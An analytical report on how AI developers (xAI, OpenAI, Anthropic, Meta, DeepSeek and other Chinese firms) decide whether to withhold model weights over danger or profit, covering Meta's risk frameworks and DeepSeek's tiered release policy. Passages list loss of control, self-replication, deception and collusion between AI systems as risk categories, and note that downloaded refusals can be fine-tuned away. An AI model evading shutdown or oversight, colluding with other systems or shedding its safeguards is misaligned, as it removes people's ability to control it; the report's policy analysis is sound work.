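Profit explains the timing of xAI's Grok 2.5 release better than danger does. Musk tied the release to the model's age, not to a test result, and the licence limits commercial derivatives, as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* reports.

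A wait of a year or more for Grok 3's weights didn't lengthen the gap between closed and open-weight models. By the time the weights were due, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 already scored slightly higher than Grok 4, Grok 3's successor. A longer wait by xAI would not have deprived anyone of that level of capability.

### Hacking in 2025 and 2026

The newest cases involve more serious dangers. OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025 for more safety tests, then released them in August. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 also came out after testing was finished. The known delays lasted weeks.

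Closed developers have recently made more costly decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

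These decisions are evidence that worry about hacking can now move the release date of a very valuable product. But Anthropic can spend its six weeks on service-side safeguards, which an open-weight developer can't rely on. An open-weight developer's wait is useful only if other people spend the time fixing their software, or if the developer uses it to alter the model itself. (A delay by a closed developer can also shorten the gap, since the public gets the closed model later while open-weight developers keep working.)

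### The cases by stated reason

| Stated reason | Model | Time held back | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse; others had released larger models |
| Danger | Meta's LLaMA | Days | A leak |
| Danger | Meta's Voicebox | More than 3 years | No known release |
| Danger | Kyutai's voice cloning | 6 months | Kyutai's own next model |
| Danger, after misuse | Microsoft's VibeVoice 7B | None; withdrawn after 10 days | Copies stayed online |
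| Missing tests | Meta's Llama 2 34B | More than 3 years | No known release |
| Missing tests | Microsoft's WizardLM-2 | None; withdrawn within hours | Copies stayed online |
| None given, probably profit | xAI's Grok 2.5 | At least 7 months | Newer models replaced it |
| None given, probably profit | xAI's Grok 3 | At least 17 months | Still closed in July 2026 |

None of these developers cited law or weak performance as a reason for withholding weights, although weak performance may have been why Meta withheld Llama 2 34B. Meta did cite European regulation in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models from users in the EU.

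### Precedent, or a series of short delays?

The public cases are a biased sample. If a company trains a dangerous model, decides not to publish it and tells nobody, outsiders can't count the case, so restraint could be more common than the table suggests. There is also a bias in the other direction, because calling a model dangerous is good advertising. The commentator Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, made this point about Claude Mythos Preview, but he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. Some removals are unexplained. Microsoft deleted its Mage-Flow image models from Hugging Face in July 2026, and 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* mentions no reason, only that users were passing around copies.

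The hopeful reading is that these cases set precedents. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 for nine months over largely speculative harms, and other groups voluntarily followed its example. Developers who did that over fake news might do more when the evidence of danger is stronger, as it is now. GPT-2 could write passable text, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Even half of GPT-2's delay would matter today, because some estimates put the entire gap in hacking ability between open and closed models at about four or five months.

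The way these delays ended gives less reason for hope. Someone leaked LLaMA, other groups released models larger than GPT-2, and Kyutai changed its mind. The engineer Chip Huyen argued in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release had not been particularly useful because others could replicate the work so easily, though it might set a precedent. The groups that waited alongside OpenAI were mostly research teams and a start-up, in a field with few paying customers. Moonshot and Z.AI have far more to lose by waiting while a rival publishes.

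I find the second reading more persuasive for the gap as a whole, because one release is enough to end it.

Developers may also have drawn the wrong lesson from GPT-2. The harms people feared never occurred, and the industry largely gave up on withholding in favour of testing models and adding safeguards, which works much better for models that stay on a company's servers. Developers could draw a similar lesson about hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos in April. He thinks GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos's level of capability, although Epoch's estimate of its lag implies a lower level. A month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he had seen little public evidence of greater harm.

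In the follow-up, written in late October after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was more nervous about it than before. He described how Epoch's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and Lambert expects defenders to muddle through. If other open-weight developers come to share that view, they will see little reason to wait longer before releasing their next model, even if it is considerably more dangerous.

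## What has Meta said it will keep closed, and what has it released?

Meta was once the best-known developer of open-weight models. It has said since 2024 that it might stop publishing weights if its models became dangerous enough, and in 2025 it wrote rules for deciding when. It has not promised to keep any particular model closed permanently. In 2026 it kept its strongest models closed and published the weights of a small model and an older large one. Those choices follow the models' commercial value more closely than their measured danger.

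### The case for openness, and an exception

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models. In a passage that the blog Intelligibberish quotes, he called open-source AI "the world's best shot at harnessing this technology" for economic opportunity and security. He also argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models.

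That April, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model if there was some qualitative change in what it could do and the company thought release would be irresponsible. He offered no test for recognising such a change.

### The rules of February 2025

Meta wrote a test the following February. The Frontier AI Framework, which Meta (2025) published shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, starts from six catastrophic outcomes. Three involve computers:

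- An AI breaks into a large, well-protected company network from start to finish, for example to steal secrets or demand a ransom.
- An AI finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. A human expert team would need a month or more to find such a flaw.
- An AI runs long scams on its own, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, and causes widespread economic damage.

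The other three involve chemical and biological weapons:

- Small groups with little or moderate skill make known weapons of medium impact.
- Skilled, well-resourced groups make biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones.
- Groups with extensive resources develop new kinds of biological weapon faster.

Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios for each outcome, eight in all. Each describes an essential step toward the catastrophe, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then tests how much a model would help with that step and assigns one of three levels.

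| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It gives no significant help towards any threat scenario | Meta may release it |
| High | It gives significant help towards a scenario, but not enough to carry it out | Do not release; limit access to a core research team; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and no safeguard can prevent this in the planned form of release | Stop development; limit access to a few experts; look for safeguards |

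A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that model. If a new Llama could carry out the network break-in by itself, but criminals could do the same with another company's model, Llama would not reach the critical level. Meta's strictest rule therefore depended partly on what its rivals had released.

The high level matters more for open weights because a model reaches it first and it already rules out release. It has no uniqueness condition, but its boundary is vague. Meta wrote that the science of testing was too weak to give a definite number for significant help, and left the final judgement to senior staff. Meta defines an uplift study, the experiment that measures such help, as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so other companies' models also affect the result.

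If a model appeared to reach the critical level, Meta would pause development and check whether the attacker would still face any other obstacle to causing the catastrophe. If so, Meta would add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the model could drop to high. Meta could therefore rewrite the rule after a model had triggered it, though it still could not release a model that dropped to high until it had reduced the risk.

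### Two reasons on one day

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on what he called personal superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans and helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes him. The Decoder took this to mean that Meta, which had released earlier Llama models, would probably not release its most advanced AI. Zuckerberg didn't mention a threshold or say which models he had in mind.

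On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg also gave commercial reasons. He said Meta had never opened everything and expected to keep sharing leading open models. But he said some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether releasing those would mainly help competitors. He mentioned safety as a separate concern that would grow as superintelligence approached.

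By then Meta also had a stronger financial reason to keep its new models closed, because it had spent so much on catching up. Critics had alleged that the training data for Llama 4, its latest open-weight family, contained answers to benchmark questions. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

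### Muse Spark stays closed

The result was Muse Spark, which Meta launched in its own apps on 8 April 2026, with a private API preview for selected users. In Fortune, Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push into AI. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), discussed the model's safety at length but gave no reason for withholding the weights.

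Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards met the high threshold for chemical and biological risks, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help with one of the threat scenarios. The report rated hacking risk moderate or lower. On CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, Muse Spark scored 43.5%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

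With safeguards in place, Meta lowered Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk rating to moderate. Some safeguards were refusals trained into the model, while others ran on Meta's service, where they detected persistent abuse and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. The moderate rating therefore applied to Muse Spark inside Meta's products and would not have applied to a downloaded copy.

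In June 2026, Wang said danger was the reason for the closed release. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. He also said other laboratories were having the same problem. He gave this explanation two months after the launch, but the April report already contained evidence for the biology finding.

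It is less clear how much dangerous knowledge the public would have gained from Muse Spark's weights. Meta compared it with three unnamed open-source models on tests of the steps that usually hold attackers back. The best of them scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0), lower on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7) and the same on practical execution (92.0). Anyone who could download that model may already have had much of the help Meta was worried about.

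### What changed in the rules

Meta revised its framework the day before the launch and renamed it. The changes in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* run in both directions.

Some of the main rules have loosened less than their new labels suggest. For a critical rating, the label changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high rating, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the 2025 version already allowed Meta to resume development once it had found adequate safeguards, and to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Both versions allow release only after Meta judges the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

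Meta made it easier for a model to be rated high. A model now reaches that level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor, even if the scenario could happen without the model. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical level. Meta also stopped counting general-purpose AI among the existing tools that can show a danger isn't new, so another company's open-weight model is now weaker evidence that a danger already exists. The company in the first hacking scenario now needs only typical security for its kind, whereas the 2025 version described a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection.

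The 2025 version of Meta's framework covered models at or beyond the industry's frontier. The 2026 version also covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a dangerous area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model can therefore be covered even if Chinese developers have already published better ones. Meta also added a third area of risk, loss of control, which concerns AI systems that people can no longer test reliably or monitor.

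Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the same standards for open, API and closed releases, with no separate threshold for open weights. But a model's rating depends on how Meta plans to release it, and Meta has to test more severely before publishing weights. Its staff must train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. They must also assume that attackers can retrain it, whereas for a closed model they consider only people who try to trick it through the API.

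To assess hacking risk, Meta first gives the model simple exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk until harder tests are finished. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model takes over a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, or writes a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

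The biology rules fit open weights less well. In Meta's example of an acceptable result, a model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions that could support weapons development, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. These numbers measure a model's willingness to help, which anyone who downloads the weights can change by fine-tuning.

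In the 2025 version, an unnamed leadership team approved releases. Now either Wang, the chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, can approve them. Wang also runs the laboratory that makes the models. Meta promised reports on each major release, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by its board, but gave no outsider the power to stop a release.

Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, was the first test of the new rules on hacking. Its score on Cybench, a set of simpler hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking before safeguards, and it kept the high rating in biology and chemistry. The model was still far behind on harder work, scoring 0.8% on ExploitGym, which tests writing exploits, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. So Meta's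 rules can produce a high rating well before a model reaches the frontier. Meta again added safeguards, including monitoring users over time, and offered the model through an API.

### A small model, then an older one

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model (SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026)). The base model has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists the model's risk as moderate or lower in all three areas, but Meta inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control.

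In *The Future is for Everyone*, a new essay published around the same time, Zuckerberg called a "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. The essay is more about giving many people access to AI than about letting them download models. He promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power, and Meta can provide both without releasing the weights.

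He drew that distinction himself in a September interview. He called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to hold back models, and argued that the answer to an AI that can hack is to give everyone an AI that can strengthen their defences. But he added that not everything Meta does is open source, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. By his reasoning, a company that sells access to a closed model isn't holding it back.

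Meta was meanwhile planning to publish Muse Spark 1.2. On 2 September it released a stronger version, 1.3, and had not decided whether to publish those weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Wang said 1.3 was ahead of every current Chinese model. If he was right, its weights would have been the most capable anyone could download, so this was a decision that could have changed the closed-to-open gap. (European rules may have been a consideration as well, since models with systemic risk lose an exemption that other open-source models enjoy.)

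Two releases followed within three days. On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as Meta's most capable models. Customers can use Wonder through Meta's API, but only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use Wonder Full. Meta would not say whether it would open either model, though Wang said "we're still committed to open source" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

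On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. It fits on two top-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). So a well-funded individual could run it without renting a data centre.

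Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training, because it scores only about a point below version 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and Wang said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2. If so, Meta had the model for at least 66 days before publishing it.

The licence is much stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert reports that these terms extend to the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear whether developers may train other models on its answers. Companies may use the model for research and internal applications.

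### How did Muse Spark Open pass?

Meta said it tested Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a successor to the April document, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It directed readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. Meta therefore released the weights before the full report, which is awkward because it can't reverse the release.

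The claim needs explaining, because Meta had rated both earlier versions high risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards were applied. Version 1.1 had also come close enough to high risk in hacking that Meta could not rule it out. A later version in the same family would presumably start from a similar rating. Meta had lowered the earlier versions to moderate risk partly by monitoring users, which it can't do when people download a model and run it themselves.

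In its announcement, Meta named only one measure specific to this release, which was additional safety post-training. The model card, as Lambert quotes it, describes this as making the model more robust against misuse when it runs without outside safeguards, and recommends that developers add their own. That does little against someone who fine-tunes the refusals away, a threat the April framework called for Meta to prepare for.

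The model could have passed for other reasons. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge as well as adding refusals, or its harder tests may have shown that the earlier ratings were too cautious. Meta may also have changed the thresholds when it renamed the framework. Data filtering alone is less likely to explain the pass, because Meta had already filtered the training data for the original Muse Spark and still gave it a high rating. The best evidence would come from serious fine-tuning of the released weights on biology and hacking, followed by a test without safeguards and a comparison of the score with the threshold.

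### Danger or competition?

If Meta bases its decisions on danger, it would keep models with high risk ratings closed and release those with moderate ratings. If it bases them on competition, it would keep whichever model it most wants to sell and release those it can give away without much harm to its business.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access | What Meta found or said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | High in biology and chemistry before safeguards |
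| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API | The same, and high not ruled out in hacking |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights | Moderate or lower in all areas |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Undecided about the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed, with an API | Would not say whether it will open the weights |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights | Met the thresholds for release |

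Most of these dates fit both explanations. Muse Glimmer, for example, was too small to be a great loss or a great threat.

Muse Spark Open is the case where competition and danger, as explanations for what Meta withholds, predict different decisions. By October it was no longer Meta's best product, so Meta had little to lose by giving it away, and a company guided by competition would publish it. But nothing public suggests that the underlying model had become less dangerous than its predecessors, so a company guided by danger would keep it closed unless the safety work had really removed the risk. Meta published it three days after putting a better product on sale.

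Meta's business reasons had also changed since 2024. Zuckerberg could argue in 2024 that open models cost Meta little because it didn't sell access to them. In July 2026 Meta started selling access, at prices he called "very aggressive and attractive". Martin Peers of The Information wrote that the company seemed ready to spend heavily to win customers from rivals. The revenue limit in Muse Spark Open's licence also fits this change. Lambert notes that other open-weight developers use such limits to get a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell their models.

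Releasing a model's weights can help a company compete. In Lambert's experience, Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. Before October, companies that wanted an American open-weight model near the frontier had few options, and Meta could attract them by releasing a model it had already replaced twice.

How dangerous a model is still seems to affect what Meta does before publishing it. Competition alone doesn't explain why Meta would spend time on extra safety training and accept a slightly lower score, though avoiding bad publicity might. The evidence suggests that Meta chooses which models to open largely for their commercial value, and follows its safety rules in deciding how much work to do on them first.

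### Has a threshold ever stopped a release?

The original Muse Spark is the closest Meta has come to withholding a model's weights because of its dangerous capabilities. If Wang's account is right, a high rating in biology helped to keep the weights closed, which would be one of the few times a developer's written threshold has affected an open release. But Meta has not published a decision in which its framework blocked a proposed release of weights, and its April report assessed only the use of Muse Spark in Meta's own products. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the weights closed, so it may have done so even without the threshold.

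Even on the favourable reading, the threshold only delayed release, because Meta published a more advanced model from the same family a little over six months later. That is long compared with the weeks that Z.AI and Thinking Machines waited, and it would matter a great deal if every open-weight developer did the same.

Meta's wait had little effect on the gap because people could already download stronger models from other developers. Lambert places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, released in June, but below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released in July and August. The gap would have been the same if Meta had waited until Christmas instead of releasing the model in October.

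Lambert, by contrast, ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google, so publishing its weights on 12 October would have nearly closed the gap in general ability between open and closed models. Whatever Meta's motive, keeping Muse Wonder closed protected the closed models' lead. But by 5 November Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than the best models from OpenAI and Google. On this rough comparison, Meta's decision delayed the release of an open-weight model of Muse Wonder's general ability by at most 24 days.

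## What have DeepSeek and other Chinese developers promised to keep closed?

No major Chinese developer appears to have promised to keep any particular model closed permanently. DeepSeek has come closest, with a policy of 3 December 2026 that rules out publishing the weights of a model that matches the best closed models in a dangerous area, unless its staff record that the model is still safely short of a red line. Moonshot has stated a narrower aim about hacking, and MiniMax has restricted one model. Z.AI, Alibaba and Tencent have signed more general commitments.

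### How DeepSeek decides what to release

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal rules, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight releases. DeepSeek's stated reason is that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already be able to cause harm on a systemic scale, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). The rules cover four risk areas:

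- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

DeepSeek approves models separately for its online service and for release as downloadable weights, so it may approve a model for its website and API but not for download.

DeepSeek's staff test the model in each area to assess what it can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the journalist 刘 (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to from one that does deceive them. This distinction matters less for downloadable weights because users can fine-tune them. DeepSeek tests those weights without service-side safeguards.

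DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with a "frontier set" of leading closed models that outsiders can use through an API. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers in each risk area.

| Tier | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
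| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, a safeguard-free test, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier set | A red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek won't accept, regardless of what other developers have released. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its mitigations. At L2, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after people have downloaded the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

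Staff also estimate the risk in writing. According to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), they record how bad each harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is what the release would add to what people can already do. The cumulative contribution is presumably the total added by a series of releases, which OpenAI left out of its step-by-step reasoning about GPT-2.

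DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). It can instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Of these options, only a pause would necessarily withhold all of the model's capabilities.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release, describing the model and its known limits. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain the decision. DeepSeek also says that its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the four kinds of harm. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT licence it mostly uses, which puts few restrictions on how people use a model.

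### An invented model in three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. DeepSeek's actual policy has no such scale.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier set | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 77 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 70 | 56 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 72 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 34 | L1 |

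The new model averages about 56, compared with 54 for the strongest open-weight model and 68 for the frontier set. An overall ranking would class it as only a good open-weight model, and DeepSeek would miss that it is as good at hacking as the best closed models. DeepSeek avoids this by setting the tier separately in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out.

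For manipulation and loss of control, the model only needs to pass the ordinary assessment. For biology, staff must analyse how close it comes to a red line, apply strict mitigations, test it without service-side safeguards and consider a staged release. The ethics committee must then explicitly approve the release.

Hacking is the hard case. Suppose DeepSeek's experts have set the red line at a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Tested without safeguards, the new model gets into small, poorly defended networks but fails in all ten attempts on a well-defended one. The experts could judge that this leaves enough margin, record that judgment and ask the committee for approval. If the model had succeeded in three of the ten attempts, there would be no margin and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private.

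Anyone who downloads a model gets all of its abilities, so DeepSeek can't release the model's biology abilities and withhold its hacking abilities without changing the model. It might remove hacking material from the training data and train a new version that scores 68 on hacking. That score is above the strongest open-weight model's and below those of the frontier set, so the new version would be at L2 in hacking, and the committee could approve it on the same conditions as for biology. DeepSeek could still sell access to the original model through its API if that service passed a separate assessment.

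### Relative tiers and absolute red lines

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have already released, whereas its red lines are meant to be absolute. A model could therefore be at L3 in one area and still be far from any red line, if even the world's best models were not yet very dangerous in that area.

A model could also be at L1 and past a red line. Suppose the hacking red line corresponds to a score of 70, and another developer has already published the weights of a model that scores 75. A new DeepSeek model that scores 72 is then at L1, where DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could still stop the release, since it promises not to publish any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But because a more dangerous model would already be public, its staff would probably find that the release added little risk.

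The relative part makes some sense, because full precautions would be wasted effort on a model weaker than one people can already download. But it also means the open-weight developer with the weakest rules can lower DeepSeek's standard, since a rival's release can move a DeepSeek model from L3 to L1 without making it any safer.

Other companies have mostly started with absolute thresholds. Every policy that the evaluator METR studied for the original 2024 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set thresholds for capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's first framework mixed the two approaches, since a model reached the critical level only if it would enable a catastrophe that wouldn't happen without it.

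DeepSeek's strictest rule, for models at L3, will rarely apply until open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones. They now trail by several months, and a model that matches the closed models of five months ago is normally still below today's, so it is at L2 at most. DeepSeek's own models have recently trailed other open-weight models too, and if its next one falls short of Kimi K3.1 Pro in some area, it will be at L1 there.

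It could matter slightly earlier than this suggests, because the frontier set includes only models that outsiders can use through an API. If DeepSeek leaves out of that set the stronger models that closed developers keep to themselves, one of its own models could reach L3 while still well behind the best model in existence.

L2 is the tier that matters most for the closed-to-open gap, because it applies whenever DeepSeek is about to publish the most dangerous open-weight model yet in some area, and that kind of release ends the gap. But DeepSeek sets no minimum wait at L2. The analysis, tests and committee approval might take a few weeks, or no longer than DeepSeek already spends preparing a release.

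### Who draws the line, and who checks?

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers to decide whether a model has crossed its red lines. This avoids dependence on a fixed test that models may soon outgrow, and Meta made the same choice in 2025. But it also leaves experts plenty of room to find that a model is "safely" below a line after their employer has spent heavily on training it. A number chosen in advance would at least make it obvious when DeepSeek changed its standard.

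The margins are even harder to check. DeepSeek has to record them internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders will see the summary on the model card. Once the weights are public, they can run their own tests to find out whether the margin was real, but a bad result would come too late to withhold the model.

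DeepSeek's AI ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve any release of weights at L2 or L3. Its seven or more members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

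This arrangement is better than Meta's, where the executive who runs the laboratory can approve a release himself. The safety and legal staff on the committee have reasons to object that a product manager may not. But all the regular members work for a company that benefits from the release, and being invited to the committee doesn't give an expert a veto.

Nobody outside DeepSeek enforces any of this. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek can rewrite the policy at any time, and its current status is uncertain because Guancha reported that the document disappeared from the company's website within a day. DeepSeek could arguably publish an L3 model with only a one-line statement that the margin was adequate and still keep its word.

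DeepSeek could fix part of this with little effort by letting an outside group see the red-line analysis before a release and publish its opinion. That would make the recorded margin much more convincing. DeepSeek has already commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to test a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Concordia published the results in November.

In a less discussed part of the policy, DeepSeek promises to protect its models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. This matters for any developer that holds back weights. If an L3 model leaked as LLaMA did, the committee's decision on whether to release it would be irrelevant.

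### Why DeepSeek intends to keep publishing weights

DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to keep releasing models. In it, the company repeats its commitment to an open-source approach, which it had already stated in its explanation of how DeepSeek models work.

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up academic research and help companies build new products. It says outsiders can examine a model's behaviour without having to trust its developer, and organisations can keep their data on their own machines by running the model there. It also argues that defenders can adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and that having these models alongside closed systems makes society less dependent on any single service.

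Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its break-in, which lends some support to the argument about defenders. The example shows that defenders benefit from having a capable open-weight model, but not that they need the newest one as soon as it is finished. DeepSeek weighs the benefits to defenders against the potential for misuse when it decides on a release, so a committee that wants to publish will usually be able to cite some benefit to defenders.

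### What the other companies have signed

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only mainland Chinese company among them, and MiniMax joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

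Publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, so this promise restricts open releases. But each company sets its own thresholds, which it was supposed to publish in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax did so in time, so it was unclear which models they had promised to withhold.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. They did not name a level of danger at which a company has to keep its weights private, so a company could find that its model was dangerous, disclose this and still publish the weights without breaking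 the commitments.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more specific. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the first version in July 2025. It sets red lines for risks that a developer should not tolerate and yellow lines that give an early warning. A developer can release a model that is below both lines with routine monitoring. If the model crosses only a yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

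Taken literally, the yellow zone would already rule out many open releases, because a developer can't control the deployment of a model that anyone can download. The Shanghai laboratory has applied the lines to hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It first tested leading models in mid-2025 and found that none had crossed a red line, but those models were much weaker than today's.

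The framework doesn't bind any company that hasn't adopted it. It has influence when companies borrow from it, as DeepSeek did when it referred to the red-line categories in version 2.0. Those categories give DeepSeek's experts a starting point they didn't invent, though they still have to judge how close a particular model has come to a red line.

Z.AI has gone beyond the commitments it signed in 2024 by co-writing the open-weight framework of Tse and colleagues and by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The framework gives guidelines for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.AI to anything about its next model, though it would be embarrassing for the company to ignore advice it helped write.

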